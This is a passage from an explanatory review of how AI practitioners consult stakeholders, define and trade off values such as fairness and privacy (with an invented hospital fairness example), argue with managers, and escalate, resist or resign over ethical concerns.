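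The exercise changed the rules, but it was still a consultation on Arnstein's ladder because OpenAI wrote the document, chose how to ask about it and decided which proposals to accept. Broad agreement can also hide strong objections from a minority. Even if a survey of 1,000 people covered only 20 countries, it would average 50 people per country, too few to represent the different groups within each one.

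A change to the rules doesn't necessarily change what a model does. OpenAI was already testing its models against the Model Spec on a set of difficult examples, so it could have run similar tests before and after the survey to see whether the changes had any effect. According to Longterm Wiki, the company published the survey data, which lets outsiders check whether people agreed as much as OpenAI thought. Publishing the data is more open than the practices Groves and colleagues heard about.

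### Stand-ins and simulated participants

When people are hard to reach, teams often ask someone else to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children and actors playing patients. One company asked employees to represent the demographic groups they belonged to. Stand-ins may know something useful, but an employee of a technology company probably differs from other members of the same group in income, education and opinion of the product.

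Some projects used a model to stand in for people. One team was designing a system to allocate resources that volunteers then had to deliver. The team could not ask people to vote 100 times a day, so it had them compare pairs of options and trained a model on their choices to vote in their place.

People's priorities changed while they were making the comparisons. Someone might start by preferring resources close to home, then wonder whether poverty in other areas should count too. The model could only record their preferences at one moment. It might be better to ask people again regularly and let them correct the model's votes, though that would take some of the time the model was supposed to save.

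A language model playing a participant is further removed from the people it represents than the voting model, which learned from their own choices. The language model relies mainly on text that others wrote. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants with generative AI, whose supporters hoped to save money and collect more diverse data. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people conflicts with the reasons for involving them, which include representing them and understanding their experience.

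The InstructAI simulator's invented lecturers soon began to repeat their problems. Such a simulator can still be useful for practising an interview or finding obvious faults before users spend time on a test. It is less likely to reveal a problem that neither the team nor the people who wrote the training text had thought of.

Better models may make these simulations more accurate, but even a perfect prediction of what people would say only gives developers information. It doesn't let those people refuse, bargain or change their minds after hearing each other's arguments. This may not matter much when developers are choosing between two button labels, but simulated objections can't replace letting people object to a system that decides who gets a benefit.

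### Judging the interests of people who are hard to reach

Some people are difficult to consult however much a company is willing to spend. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied AI systems for combating human trafficking. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who worked on such systems in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Nearly all wanted to reduce exploitation, but few described any direct contact with survivors or exploited workers.

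Interviewees had very different ideas about what end users and affected communities needed. One interviewee's organisation had built a chatbot for people who might be in an exploitative situation. The team assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, doesn't collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a button for leaving quickly. The organisation designed it with people who had experienced exploitation.

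An investigator who worked with data from the dark web, a part of the internet that hides users' identities, saw failing to find victims as the main danger. This interviewee was willing to combine personal data from many sources and thought that protecting data at all costs would hinder the search. The investigator saw being able to trace someone as a way to help that person, whereas the chatbot team saw it as a risk to them. Both had survivors' interests in mind, but it is hard to know when each was right without asking survivors.

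Professional background influenced which harms people noticed. When the interviewers asked another investigator whether demographic data could lead to racial profiling, the investigator had almost nothing to say. An interviewee with experience in both universities and law enforcement worried about surveillance and biased training data, and pointed out that a system that prioritizes only women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable.

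Other practitioners saw that they should consult the people affected but could not. A researcher on a fellowship wanted to spend time with the communities that a tool for detecting forced labour would affect. The fellowship provided neither the money nor the contacts, and the researcher lost motivation and left the prototype unfinished. Non-profit organisations had conflicting incentives. One adviser said that a non-profit's real customer is the donor rather than the person it is trying to help.

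Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not interview survivors or workers, so they can't say whose judgement was closest to what those people wanted. Their study does show that profit is not the only reason developers neglect affected communities. The interviewees mostly cared about the people concerned, but they also needed time, contacts and the authority to act on what they learned.

One team at a research institute had enough time to meet workers while developing a screening tool for them. Staff who worked directly with these workers wanted the tool to collect photographs to help distinguish people with similar names. The developers decided that collecting photographs was too dangerous for the workers and left them out. The tool also includes a question about whether workers want help to leave their situation, so the developers don't have to guess.

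## Deciding what a value means and which value comes first

The developers who left photographs out of their screening tool had to weigh two ways of looking after workers against each other. Most teams face a similar choice. They first need to agree on what each value requires of the product, and colleagues who all support fairness may mean different things by it.

### From a word to a test

Before a team can test a system for fairness, it has to decide which people to compare, which errors matter, what data to use and how big a difference to accept. For a model that looks for signs of a disease, the team might require that it find at least 75% of the ill patients in every ethnic group in last year's clinic records, and that this share differ by no more than five percentage points between any two groups. An engineer can check this requirement fairly quickly, but agreeing on it is harder because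 someone could reasonably object to every detail. A patient might want the team to compare age groups too, and a doctor might care more about false alarms.

Many teams don't get as far as deciding what a value means or which value comes first. A policy adviser at a large technology company complained to Varanasi and Goyal in 2022 about "ineffective moralizing", in which practitioners talked about a value without asking whether it applied to their product or what it would mean in different uses.

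Another participant, who oversaw a model for health recommendations, said that someone who applies fairness without thinking about the context may call an accurate model biased. Some ethnic groups are more prone to certain conditions, so an accurate model will pick out more of their members. In the participant's view, that result is correct. Whether the participant is right depends partly on how the team measures fairness.

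### A constructed example

In this invented example, a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to call in for further tests. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 200 ill in group one and 100 in group two. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. It flags 160 ill and 80 healthy people in group one (240 in total), and 80 ill and 90 healthy people in group two (170 in total).

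| Measure | Group one | Group two | Who might want it to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate: ill people flagged ÷ all ill people | 80% | 80% | Ill patients, who want the model to find them as often as anyone else |
| False-alarm rate: healthy people flagged ÷ all healthy people | 10% | 10% | Healthy patients, who want to avoid needless tests |
| Flag rate: people flagged ÷ everyone | 24% | 17% | A community organisation that wants each group to get the same share of follow-up care |
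| Precision: ill people flagged ÷ people flagged | 67% | 47% | Doctors, who want a flag to mean the same thing for every patient |

The model is fair by the first two measures and unfair by the others. If *p* is the share of a group that is ill, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Both groups have the same *d* and *f*, but *p* is 0.2 in group one and 0.1 in group two, so precision has to differ.

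The hospital could make the flag rates equal by cutting group one's flags at random from 240 to 170. About 47 ill patients would lose their flags, and the detection rate in group one would fall from 80% to about 57%. Fewer ill patients would probably lose their flags if the hospital instead removed those with the lowest risk scores. The hospital could also equalize the rates by adding 70 flags at random in group two, but about 68 of these would go to healthy people and only about two to ill people.

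Making precision equal would make the false-alarm rates unequal. To raise group two's precision to 67% while still finding 80% of its ill members, the model could wrongly flag at most 40 of the group's healthy members, instead of 90. Their false-alarm rate would be 4.4%, while healthy people in group one would still face a rate of 10%.

This seems to support the participant with the health model, since equal flag rates would mean that ill patients miss follow-up tests. But the calculation assumes that the hospital knows who is ill. Suppose group two has less access to doctors, and another 100 of its members are ill without a diagnosis. If the model flags them at the same 10% rate as healthy people, it finds only 90 of the group's 200 ill members, or 45%. The hospital would still measure 80%, because it counts only diagnosed patients. A community organisation that distrusts the records therefore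 has a good reason to ask about flag rates.

The best measure also depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. In Amsterdam they were investigated, so the city tried to distribute wrong flags equally across groups. In a hospital, missing an illness may be the worse mistake, which makes the detection rate a better starting point.

Practitioners often struggle with these distinctions. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2025 in which people who wanted to use fairness software did not understand the difference between disparate impact, which compares flag rates, and equal opportunity, which compares detection rates. The hospital's model passes the equal opportunity test but fails the disparate impact test, so someone who confuses the two measures could report either result as "the" fairness score.

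In studies from 2023 and 2024, practitioners had trouble defining a fair output for generative AI because these systems can produce so many different outputs and it is unclear which groups they affect. A team testing a chatbot that writes reference letters, for example, has no list of correct letters to compare them with. The team could request letters for candidates who differ only in name, but it would still have to decide whether a slightly cooler tone counts as unfair.

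### Values that teams put off

Teams tended to start with privacy and security, the values that most of Varanasi and Goyal's participants felt comfortable discussing. A user researcher in finance said the work happened "in layers". Teams looked at privacy first because everyone knew about it and had probably already worked on it, and only then turned to fairness or explainability. They usually had one or two months, so a value that nobody had worked with before was hard to argue for.

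Three participants postponed addressing values, such as non-maleficence (avoiding harm), that seemed abstract and had no benchmark, or agreed measure for comparing results. They contrasted non-maleficence with interpretability, for which engineers can use techniques such as LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular prediction. But a value could be left out of the product even when techniques for it existed. Two practitioners who had gone out of their way to learn newer interpretability methods found that their teammates bargained for accuracy instead, because it was easier to achieve and took less computing power.

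Some values have few measures. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) sorted 791 measures of AI ethics by principle. Fairness had 367, transparency 167, privacy 112 and trust 84. Seven other principles, including non-maleficence, dignity, solidarity and human autonomy, had only 79 between them.

But these counts don't explain why privacy comes first, because fairness has more than three times as many measures. Support from legal and compliance departments probably matters more. Having many measures may even make it harder to agree on what a value means, as the hospital example suggests, because each party can find one that supports its case.

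A team can still partly measure a value that has no benchmark. For non-maleficence, it could count how often particular harms occur, such as a healthy patient having an invasive test because of a wrong flag. These counts don't cover everything the word means, but the team can check them and other people can dispute them.

Fairness has probably become more familiar since 2022, now that many companies test for it routinely. The same is less likely for dignity or solidarity, because few companies have a department to promote them and few researchers have tried to measure them.

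### One definition or many, now or later

Colleagues also disagree about how widely a definition should apply. A senior data scientist at a non-profit institute told Varanasi and Goyal that about half the team believed in one set of values for all the organisation's products. The other half were "vehemently opposed" and thought values always depend on the model and the project.

If every project defines fairness for itself, a team can choose the definition its product already meets. A single definition prevents this, but one written for hospital patients may make no sense for film recommendations. An organisation could set a general commitment to fairness and let each team choose how to measure it, provided that the team explains its choice to someone outside it. This would not satisfy everyone at the institute, because people there also disagreed about whose perspectives should shape the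 general commitment.

People in different roles may also want different things from the same value. One user researcher working on a conversational large language model wanted interpretability to understand why the model misbehaved, while users wanted a simple account of what it was doing. The researcher had to represent the users and work constantly to keep the two needs apart. A detailed technical explanation could have met the researcher's need but left users more confused.

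Practitioners and users disagreed over timing. An analyst at a financial firm said that practitioners treated values as negotiable and introduced them in stages, which let them gain experience. Three other participants gave similar accounts. Users saw the same values as absolute, because those values are often a "list of ignored rights".

The practitioners' approach is reasonable for some features. A bank that explains its loan decisions in one language this year and four next year is better than one that explains nothing, as long as it tells customers what is missing. The approach is poor for privacy, because a company can't take back personal data it has leaked. Varanasi and Goyal interviewed only practitioners, so the users' position described here is the practitioners' impression of it.

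Earlier research on technology design found that conflicts over established values, such as privacy, mostly arose while teams were building the product. Varanasi and Goyal found that most of the tension now came sooner, while people were still interpreting the values, and often contributed to teams dropping the discussion. They attribute this to newer values, such as explainability, whose definitions keep changing.

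### When one value gets in the way of another

A programme manager who advised teams at a large technology company often saw them create a privacy problem while solving a fairness problem. To make a model fairer, the teams improved its dataset or collected new demographic data. They then had to make the new data meet the company's privacy standards, and often had not expected this issue.

The fairness problem remains when the data is left out. Without knowing which group each patient belongs to, the hospital in the example could calculate that 240 of its 410 flags were right, or 59%, but not that the figure was 67% for one group and 47% for the other. One compromise is to ask patients for consent, store the group labels separately and let only the people running the fairness test see them. Some patients would refuse, and those who agreed might differ from the rest.

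Software developers have noticed the same problem in the AI tools they use themselves. A participant in *AI Where It Matters* (2025), a study of what developers want from AI in their daily work, worried that checks for bias might mean "exposing personal attributes the AI shouldn't know".

An engineer working on virtual reality told Varanasi and Goyal about a conflict between accuracy and diversity. The team wanted its model to classify objects more accurately, so it excluded objects with sensitive cultural meanings, such as those with LGBTQ references. This made the model less diverse and less fair. If the team also removed those objects from its test data, the accuracy score would not have reflected the loss, and the people who use the objects would have been the first to notice it.

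Teams in many countries seem to face such conflicts. *AI Ethics* (2022) surveyed 99 practitioners and lawmakers from twenty countries and identified "conflict in practice" as a highly severe challenge across the principles it studied. Some teams now use prioritisation exercises to find conflicts before they start building.

### The cost of raising a value late

A conflict is harder to resolve once a model exists. Participants told Varanasi and Goyal that some values came up late, either because a very vocal colleague felt strongly about them or because the team discovered a problem such as bias at the last moment. Three participants said this made their work on values less productive and left them with a bad impression of it.

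Fairness is especially hard to add late. A machine-learning engineer said that a fairness complaint usually meant rebuilding the model "from the ground-up", since the cause tended to be in the data. The team had to go back to the dataset and perhaps collect it again. It also had to get new approvals, for which the company had no standard process, so the schedule changed considerably.

A content designer at a large health technology company described the same problem from the other side. About a month before publishing content from a translation model, the designer's team would ask a knowledgeable colleague for the "bare minimum" it should do. Sometimes the colleague had not yet thought about the question and needed a month or more to put the principles into practice. The team could then either delay the launch or go ahead without an answer.

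Late objections can still be worth the trouble. One engineer pointed out that they give developers a chance to improve the product before it harms anyone. Treating every late concern as a failure of planning could also discourage people from raising problems that nobody could have seen earlier.

In their 2026 review, Deng and colleagues say responsible AI work commonly fails when teams leave it until just before or after launch. The earlier bias checks in recent studies should reduce surprises. They will help less with values that teams don't test for, or with products whose uses become clear only after release.

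### What practitioners and the public put first

Practitioners who rank values may assume that the public would rank them similarly. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, tested this by surveying three groups in the United States: 743 people matched to the census, 755 online workers of the kind who label data, and 175 AI practitioners. Removing people who failed attention checks left 516, 607 and 140 respondents.

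Each respondent chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. In the census-matched group, 76% chose safety, and over 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners' choices were more spread out. They chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the census-matched group did, and safety and performance less often.

Respondents then rated individual values in four situations: a clinic predicting disease, a bank predicting loan repayment, a company matching advertisements to viewers and a streaming service recommending films. Practitioners generally gave lower ratings than the public. After Jakesch and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as gender and politics, practitioners rated even fairness lower, although they had picked it for their top five more often than the public had. The two results are compatible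 because someone can rate every value a little lower and still put fairness nearer the top.

Finally, respondents had to choose between conflicting values. Majorities in every group put privacy above both performance and fairness, and safety above autonomy and transparency. The public was almost evenly split between fairness and performance, but people tended to favour performance for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness for the bank and the advertising company.

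These results support both sides of the argument at the non-profit institute. An organisation could reasonably adopt a rule that privacy usually comes before performance, but it would need to decide between performance and fairness project by project.

About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the census-matched group. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27% of the gap between the groups in how they valued fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance, so a company can't assume it knows what people from a disadvantaged group will say.

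The practitioner sample is the weakest part of the study. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 answered a call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. Only 2.2% were Black. The survey shows that these practitioners differed from the public, but other practitioners may differ from it in other ways.

Practitioners may also rate the values lower because they expect AI to do more good. According to *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), in 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 members of the American public and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. Those who had published were significantly more optimistic about AI's effects on medical care, education and the economy. Optimists would plausibly worry less about safeguards, though neither survey tested this.

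Asking a language model for the public's priorities would be a poor substitute for a survey. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) put similar questions to several models. In their answers, performance received the highest rating and safety the second lowest, although safety was the value the public had chosen most often in 2022. Newer models may do better, but a team would need new answers from people to find out.

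Even a good survey can't determine what a particular product should do, since a majority can be wrong about the product and may not include the people it affects most. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that teams should have to justify going against a widely held preference, which seems a sensible use of survey results.

### Why other surveys give different rankings

Deng and colleagues compared four surveys of practitioners' priorities, including this one, and reported that privacy consistently came first. Fairness and transparency ranked relatively high in two surveys and lower in the other two. Deng and colleagues attributed this difference to the surveys' different samples and contexts, but the surveys also used different questions.

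Jakesch and colleagues asked which values matter most. *AI Ethics* also asked which principles were most critical, and its respondents chose transparency, accountability and privacy. They included lawmakers, whose views on fairness and freedom differed significantly from practitioners' views.

*Ethics in the Age of AI* (2023) surveyed 100 practitioners about their awareness of AI ethics. Privacy and security was the principle most of them knew. They had learned about AI ethics mainly through workplace rules and policies, so their answers are a better guide to what employers teach than to what practitioners care about.

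In August 2024 and January 2025, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025, *Who Speaks for Ethics?*) surveyed 217 people who worked on software of all kinds and asked which ethical problems existed in their employers' products. Of the 164 problems in the written answers, 42 concerned privacy, 19 accessibility, 18 accountability and 14 transparency. A practitioner who cares deeply about fairness but works on a product with no obvious bias would have had nothing to report. Olson and colleagues do not think these descriptions generalise.

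Interview questions can also affect whether participants mention privacy at all. *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (de Morais Leça, Bento and de Souza Santos, 2024) reports interviews with 25 people at a South American software company in June and July 2024. Participants talked about fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, but nobody directly mentioned privacy or security. The interviewers had asked how people identified bias and prevented discrimination, not about responsible AI principles as such, so the omission doesn't show that the company didn't care about privacy.

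People may also rank values differently depending on whether they are building a system or using it. In *AI Where It Matters*, developers chose what they wanted from AI in their own work. The researchers' model gave a baseline chance of about 95% for choosing reliability and safety, and about 89% for privacy and security. As users, developers had priorities much like those of the American public in 2022. They gave more weight to fairness and inclusiveness for tasks whose results reach other people, such as writing documentation and communicating with stakeholders.

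### The same value for different reasons

People who choose the same value from a list may still disagree about what to do. *From Values to Frameworks* based its three manufacturing scenarios on the 12 values from Jakesch and colleagues' survey. The interviewers expected the eleven practitioners to argue in terms of those values, but most of them rarely did. They talked instead about the law, company policy and their own part of the business.

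The study sorts their arguments into three kinds. Customer-centred arguments leave the decision to the customer, as long as it is legal. One software engineer asked whether OneNote, a note-taking program, would be at fault if someone used it to plan a robbery. Design-centred arguments focus on safeguards, such as having a person make the final decision. Ethics-centred arguments appeal directly to right and wrong. One product manager said something "doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong".

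In one scenario, an AI agent assigned jobs to field workers and gave more of them to people willing to work irregular hours. It therefore favoured men, younger workers and people without children, and some customers used its recommendations to help decide bonuses and promotions. Three colleagues could all answer in a survey that the agent should be fair, yet disagree about what fairness requires. One might tell customers about the pattern and let them decide what to do. Another might add an automatic check and require a manager to approve the schedule. The third might change the algorithm even if that made it less efficient and no customer had complained.

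The evidence that each person has a settled way of reasoning is weaker. One participant gave mostly ethics-centred arguments in eight of the ten parts of the scenarios, but others moved between the three kinds. The paper describes an engineering manager as consistently customer-focused, yet also quotes the same manager as an example of design-centred reasoning. Nobody independently checked how the arguments were classified, and with eleven participants, classifying a few differently could change the pattern.

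Technical staff tended to make design-centred arguments, while some product and project staff focused on customers and others on ethics. If this pattern holds in larger samples, an engineer and a product manager could agree that a schedule is unfair but disagree about whether the supplier or the customer should fix it.

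## When stakeholders' values conflict with business interests

A product manager who learns that an AI agent's schedules are unfair to parents can rarely fix the problem alone. Somebody has to pay for the work, and a customer may like the schedules as they are.

### From a finding to a decision

Kallina and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners. Eight saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what it might learn from stakeholders. Seven thought findings from stakeholders could contradict what managers or colleagues personally believed the system should do. Nearly all saw themselves as mediators who argued for outside stakeholders as far as the company's priorities allowed.

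A mediator usually answers to both parties in a dispute, but these practitioners worked for one of them, and the other often did not know that anyone was negotiating on its behalf.

A manager who expects unwelcome answers may discourage the research, especially early on, when the answers could still change the system's purpose. If the research goes ahead, the practitioner may face pressure over the results. One interviewee felt expected to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half said it was hard to get the company to act on what it had learned. A finding can also sit in a backlog, as the street-lighting team's request did.

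The interviewee who described the pressure had also found significant risks to a vulnerable group. Management cared only about the company's reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Kallina and colleagues don't say who the group was or what "a bit" involved, so it is hard to judge how badly the company behaved.

The same person made most of the harshest remarks about management quoted in the study, including that management cared only whether customers would buy the product. The counts of eight and seven come from more people, but cover conflicts they thought possible, which is weaker evidence than actual disputes. In the survey, 23% of respondents named their company's attitude as a barrier to involving stakeholders.

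Managers' beliefs also seem to matter outside this small group. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley, in which 81% said that the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount. The developers worked on all kinds of software, and some may have blamed the boss for decisions that came from customers. But if they are broadly right, a founder who dislikes a change may still reject it after a mediator proves that it would pay for itself.

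### Arguing from revenue and reputation

A mediator has an obvious argument to use with managers who worry about bad press. In many of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners tried to persuade their leaders by promising customer trust, a stronger brand and less legal trouble later.

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, collected cases in which people tried this and other approaches. Between May and August 2022, they surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them, most of whom were building AI in some form. The engineers chose to take part because they had a story to tell, so the study can't show how common any outcome is.

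One researcher worried that a system for identifying people by their faces would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for the job, and they agreed to the easier one he suggested, checking whether two photographs show the same person.

Another engineer raised concerns on two projects and got very different responses. Several well-known crane accidents had made everyone nervous, so when he reported a possible safety problem in software for simulating construction cranes, his company launched a big investigation and found a data-entry error. On the other project, he noticed that rounding down a property's coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested a third answer, "check further", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

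He was equally right to speak up both times. The difference was probably that a crane accident could have ruined the company's reputation, while a homeowner without insurance might never learn that a rounding rule was the cause.

An invented calculation shows why this matters. Suppose it costs €200,000 to fix a fault, and there is a 5% chance of news coverage that would cost the company €2 million. The expected loss from leaving the fault alone is:

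0.05 × €2,000,000 = €100,000

A manager who counts only money will therefore leave it alone. Harm to the people affected counts only if it makes press coverage more likely or more expensive for the company, which disadvantages groups that journalists rarely write about.

Some scholars nevertheless want companies to rely more on the business case. Deng and colleagues cite Zimmer and colleagues (2022), who argue that the long-term financial value of responsible AI should be a core part of company strategy. Mediators could then point to the strategy instead of proving the value of fairness again for every product. Such a strategy could also make managers look further ahead. In the example, a 5% chance of bad press each year would add up to an expected loss of €1 million over ten years (ignoring interest), so the repair would be worth its price.

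Others think that arguing for ethics on the basis of profit changes what companies do in the name of ethics. According to Deng and colleagues, Metcalf and colleagues (2019) described organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and did little about the underlying harm. Hadley and colleagues (2024) described companies that followed ethical practices only when it suited the business. Practitioners in many other studies also said that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

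Both sides rely mostly on practitioners' accounts. These are fairly good evidence that money persuades managers, since practitioners were often present when managers made decisions. They are weaker evidence that a moral argument would have led to a better product, because it might have led to no work at all. The business case seems a good way to get a project started but a poor way to decide when it is finished, because it lets a team stop once the problem no longer threatens the company, even if it still hurts people.

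The business case also fails when nobody who pays wants the change. An interviewee in Widder and colleagues' study suggested that her company's virtual-reality product offer different skin colours and work for people with one hand. The company turned her down because "nobody asked for it", although a well-known competitor already did this.

### When a value becomes a sales argument

A company can also embrace a value for the wrong reasons. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses the language or institutions of ethics to avoid controversy and regulation without changing much. Ali and colleagues quote a definition of "ethics theater", another name for this practice, as inventing or exaggerating a company's interest in AI that works for everyone.

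A research director at a large technology company, who was helping teams make language models explainable, told Varanasi and Goyal in 2022 that he feared explainable AI was largely "an exercise in persuasion". A company might explain why customers should trust its software without showing that the software was trustworthy. He didn't accuse everyone in the field of this, but he thought companies wanted explainability mainly to sell software.

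What a company measures partly determines whether its explanations inform users or merely persuade them. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, users follow 70 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they follow 78 and 18. The company could report that acceptance rose from 80% to 96%, even though users now follow nearly all the wrong recommendations, up from half. A team that suspects its explanations are propaganda could run this comparison as a fairly simple experiment.

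Two other participants in Varanasi and Goyal's study had similar worries about privacy and trust. They feared that if they made a product "completely responsible", the company would market it as nearly perfect and customers would rely on it too much. Practitioners who felt this way were unhappy with their work on values and saw it as a "band-aid" that did not change the company's culture.

Practitioners are in an uncomfortable position, because doing their job well gives the marketing department more to advertise. That isn't a reason to do it badly, since a privacy feature still protects people when a company advertises it, provided the advertisement is accurate. Practitioners might do more good by asking to approve the claims the company makes about their work.

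### Citing the law

Regulation gives mediators an argument that doesn't depend on journalists or customers. If the fault in the invented example also carried a 10% chance of a €3 million fine, the expected loss from doing nothing would rise by €300,000 to €400,000, making the €200,000 repair the cheaper choice.

Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite legal risk to get support, and that this works particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents said they involved stakeholders partly to meet legal requirements, and these respondents ranked it as their second most important reason. Half of the interviewees also gave legal reasons. One had brought in domain experts for their "professional OK", to make sure of staying within the law.

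A law can help even before it applies. In 2022, a policy director at a consultancy told Varanasi and Goyal that companies should start responsible AI programmes early, because strong regulation was at most a year or two away and the need to comply would eventually persuade executives. Deng and colleagues also found that companies wrote policies and created jobs because they expected new rules. This effect probably weakens if governments keep postponing the rules, since managers who prepared early will seem to have wasted money.

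The greater danger is that companies find a cheaper way to comply. Suppose the company in the example can spend €30,000 on an assessment document that reduces the chance of a fine from 10% to 1%, but leaves the fault in place:

| Choice | Immediate cost | Expected fine | Expected loss from bad press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | €0 | €300,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Fix the fault | €200,000 | €0 | €0 | €200,000 |
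| Write the document | €30,000 | €30,000 | €100,000 | €160,000 |

Documenting a fault is the cheapest option, but it does nothing for the people the fault affects. Deng and colleagues call this symbolic compliance: adopting the procedures and paperwork that regulators expect without really changing what the company does. They point to Lauren Edelman's research on American employers, which responded to anti-discrimination law by building up professional personnel departments. Courts treated the new procedures as evidence that an employer had taken care, even though the procedures could exist without any real reform. Ari Waldman later observed the same pattern in privacy.

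A few studies of AI in finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, found that organisations had made fairness testing a formal requirement. But the organisations rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it, so the tests remained improvised.

Vague laws may have opposite effects. The privacy rules that Bamberger and Mulligan studied strengthened companies' privacy professionals, but the employers Edelman studied used the freedom that vague laws gave them to decide for themselves what compliance meant. One plausible explanation is that the effect depends on whether a company's professionals can stop a product or only write about it.

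The European Union's AI Act gives a mediator less support for involving stakeholders than one might expect. The phrase "promotion of stakeholders' participation", which Kallina and colleagues quote as an example of a general requirement, comes from the Act's chapter on voluntary codes of conduct for companies. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025 and its rules for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and neither obliges developers to consult the people a system affects.

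The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission proposed delaying in November 2025, require some organisations that use such systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights and list the kinds of people likely to be affected. The organisations don't have to consult those people. A practitioner could cite this duty when asking for a risk assessment, but would need another argument for meeting the affected community.

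Kallina and colleagues propose a stronger rule that would require companies to report, at the start of a project, how they had agreed on the system's objective with affected communities and how people at particular risk had been able to influence it. Deng and colleagues want companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found. Companies could treat these reports as a formality too. But the managers who worried only about bad press would at least have had to write down what they knew about the vulnerable group and what they decided to do, and a regulator could later check that record.

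### Escalating and resisting quietly

If a direct manager isn't persuaded, a practitioner can take the concern to senior management. Some of Widder and colleagues' respondents found this easier because executives had an open-door policy or team members trusted one another. Others worked for companies where senior staff called discussions of ethics a waste of time. Some people also found it hard to confront a boss they liked. One interviewee thought working remotely had helped, since he cared less about his manager's opinion.

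Escalating a concern is less likely to succeed the more the concern calls the business itself into question. Companies could often accept that a feature had a bug, but an engineer at a payday lender saw no way to raise his concern because he objected to payday lending itself. He expected that if he told the founders he would leave unless they shut the company down, they would let him go.

Appealing to a company's own principles didn't necessarily help. One interviewee worried that a job-matching application didn't vet employers properly, and quoted the organisation's code of ethics to senior management. The interviewee also said that, after an ethical concern, a director warned them that the aid sector was small and their career in it was more or less over. Another respondent took concerns to executives and started an employee discussion group, then left after seeing no progress.

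Quieter methods carry less risk. Wong, in *Exploring Values and Ethics in UX Work through Design Futuring*, draws on research with user-experience professionals at large technology companies in North America. These professionals considered values in their normal design work but also tried to change their organisations, for example by making more time for such work or getting colleagues to think about users' lives. Wong calls this "soft resistance" because they wanted to subvert existing practices but often used the industry's own language to do it.

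The researcher who steered his team away from identifying faces did something similar. He got the result he wanted, but his managers had agreed only that the team was too small. If they later hire more people, there will be no recorded reason not to build the original system.

Some engineers went further and did the work badly on purpose. One, whose employer wanted to get around spam filters, wrote a poor program and put little effort into making it work. Another only pretended to finish a task. Secret sabotage is a bad general method, even when the employer deserves little sympathy, because colleagues can't discuss an objection they don't know about and may repair the program. In medical software, a deliberate fault could also harm patients.

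### Refusing, leaving and going outside

When an employee refuses openly, management at least learns that there is a problem. Some respondents asked for another project, which was easier for senior people at companies with plenty of other work. One company had a rule that nobody had to work on software for military use. Reassignment lets employees avoid work they object to, but the project usually continues with someone else.

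Practitioners can sometimes stop work they object to by refusing to do it. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to discipline or fire him, because he wasn't going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. Interviewees thought such ultimatums worked better when several employees made them together, but few had tried to organise colleagues. One who tried some union organising found that he was doing it alone.

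People who resigned or refused work had mixed results. One engineer objected to an app that would track workers' locations on their personal phones, and proposed switching the tracking off whenever they left the site. His manager shared his concern about privacy but said the change was too much work. The engineer resigned from his contract and later heard that the client had cancelled the project. Another respondent turned down a contract, but the company hired someone else. He wished he had accepted the contract and done a bad job.

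Leaving is also much easier for some people than for others. Interviewees were able to act because they had savings, supportive parents or, in one case, a father's life insurance. Those with families to support had less freedom, as did immigrants whose visas depended on their jobs, who might have to find new work quickly or leave the country. Even raising a concern could make people ill. The engineer from the insurance project said he was so upset by what employers asked him to do that he vomited in the car park before work.

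These engineers were speaking in 2022. One said that every developer he knew had found work within a week or two of losing a job, even in the 2008 financial crisis. Employees may have less bargaining power now. In IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), the founder of a tax software company said developers were more afraid to speak up because they doubted they could find another job. He suggested gathering colleagues who shared the concern, so that no single person looked like a complainer.

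The article also reports that more than half of the developers in Miklian and Hoelscher's 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and that 74% said they would implement a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. The second result suggests that a company that wants such a feature can usually find someone to build it, although people don't always do what they say they would, and some developers may have had a justifiable security measure in mind.

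The last option is to tell people outside the company. This can be costly even when the employee is only publishing research. According to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Google fired Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the bias and environmental costs of ever larger language models. (Google said that it had accepted her resignation.)

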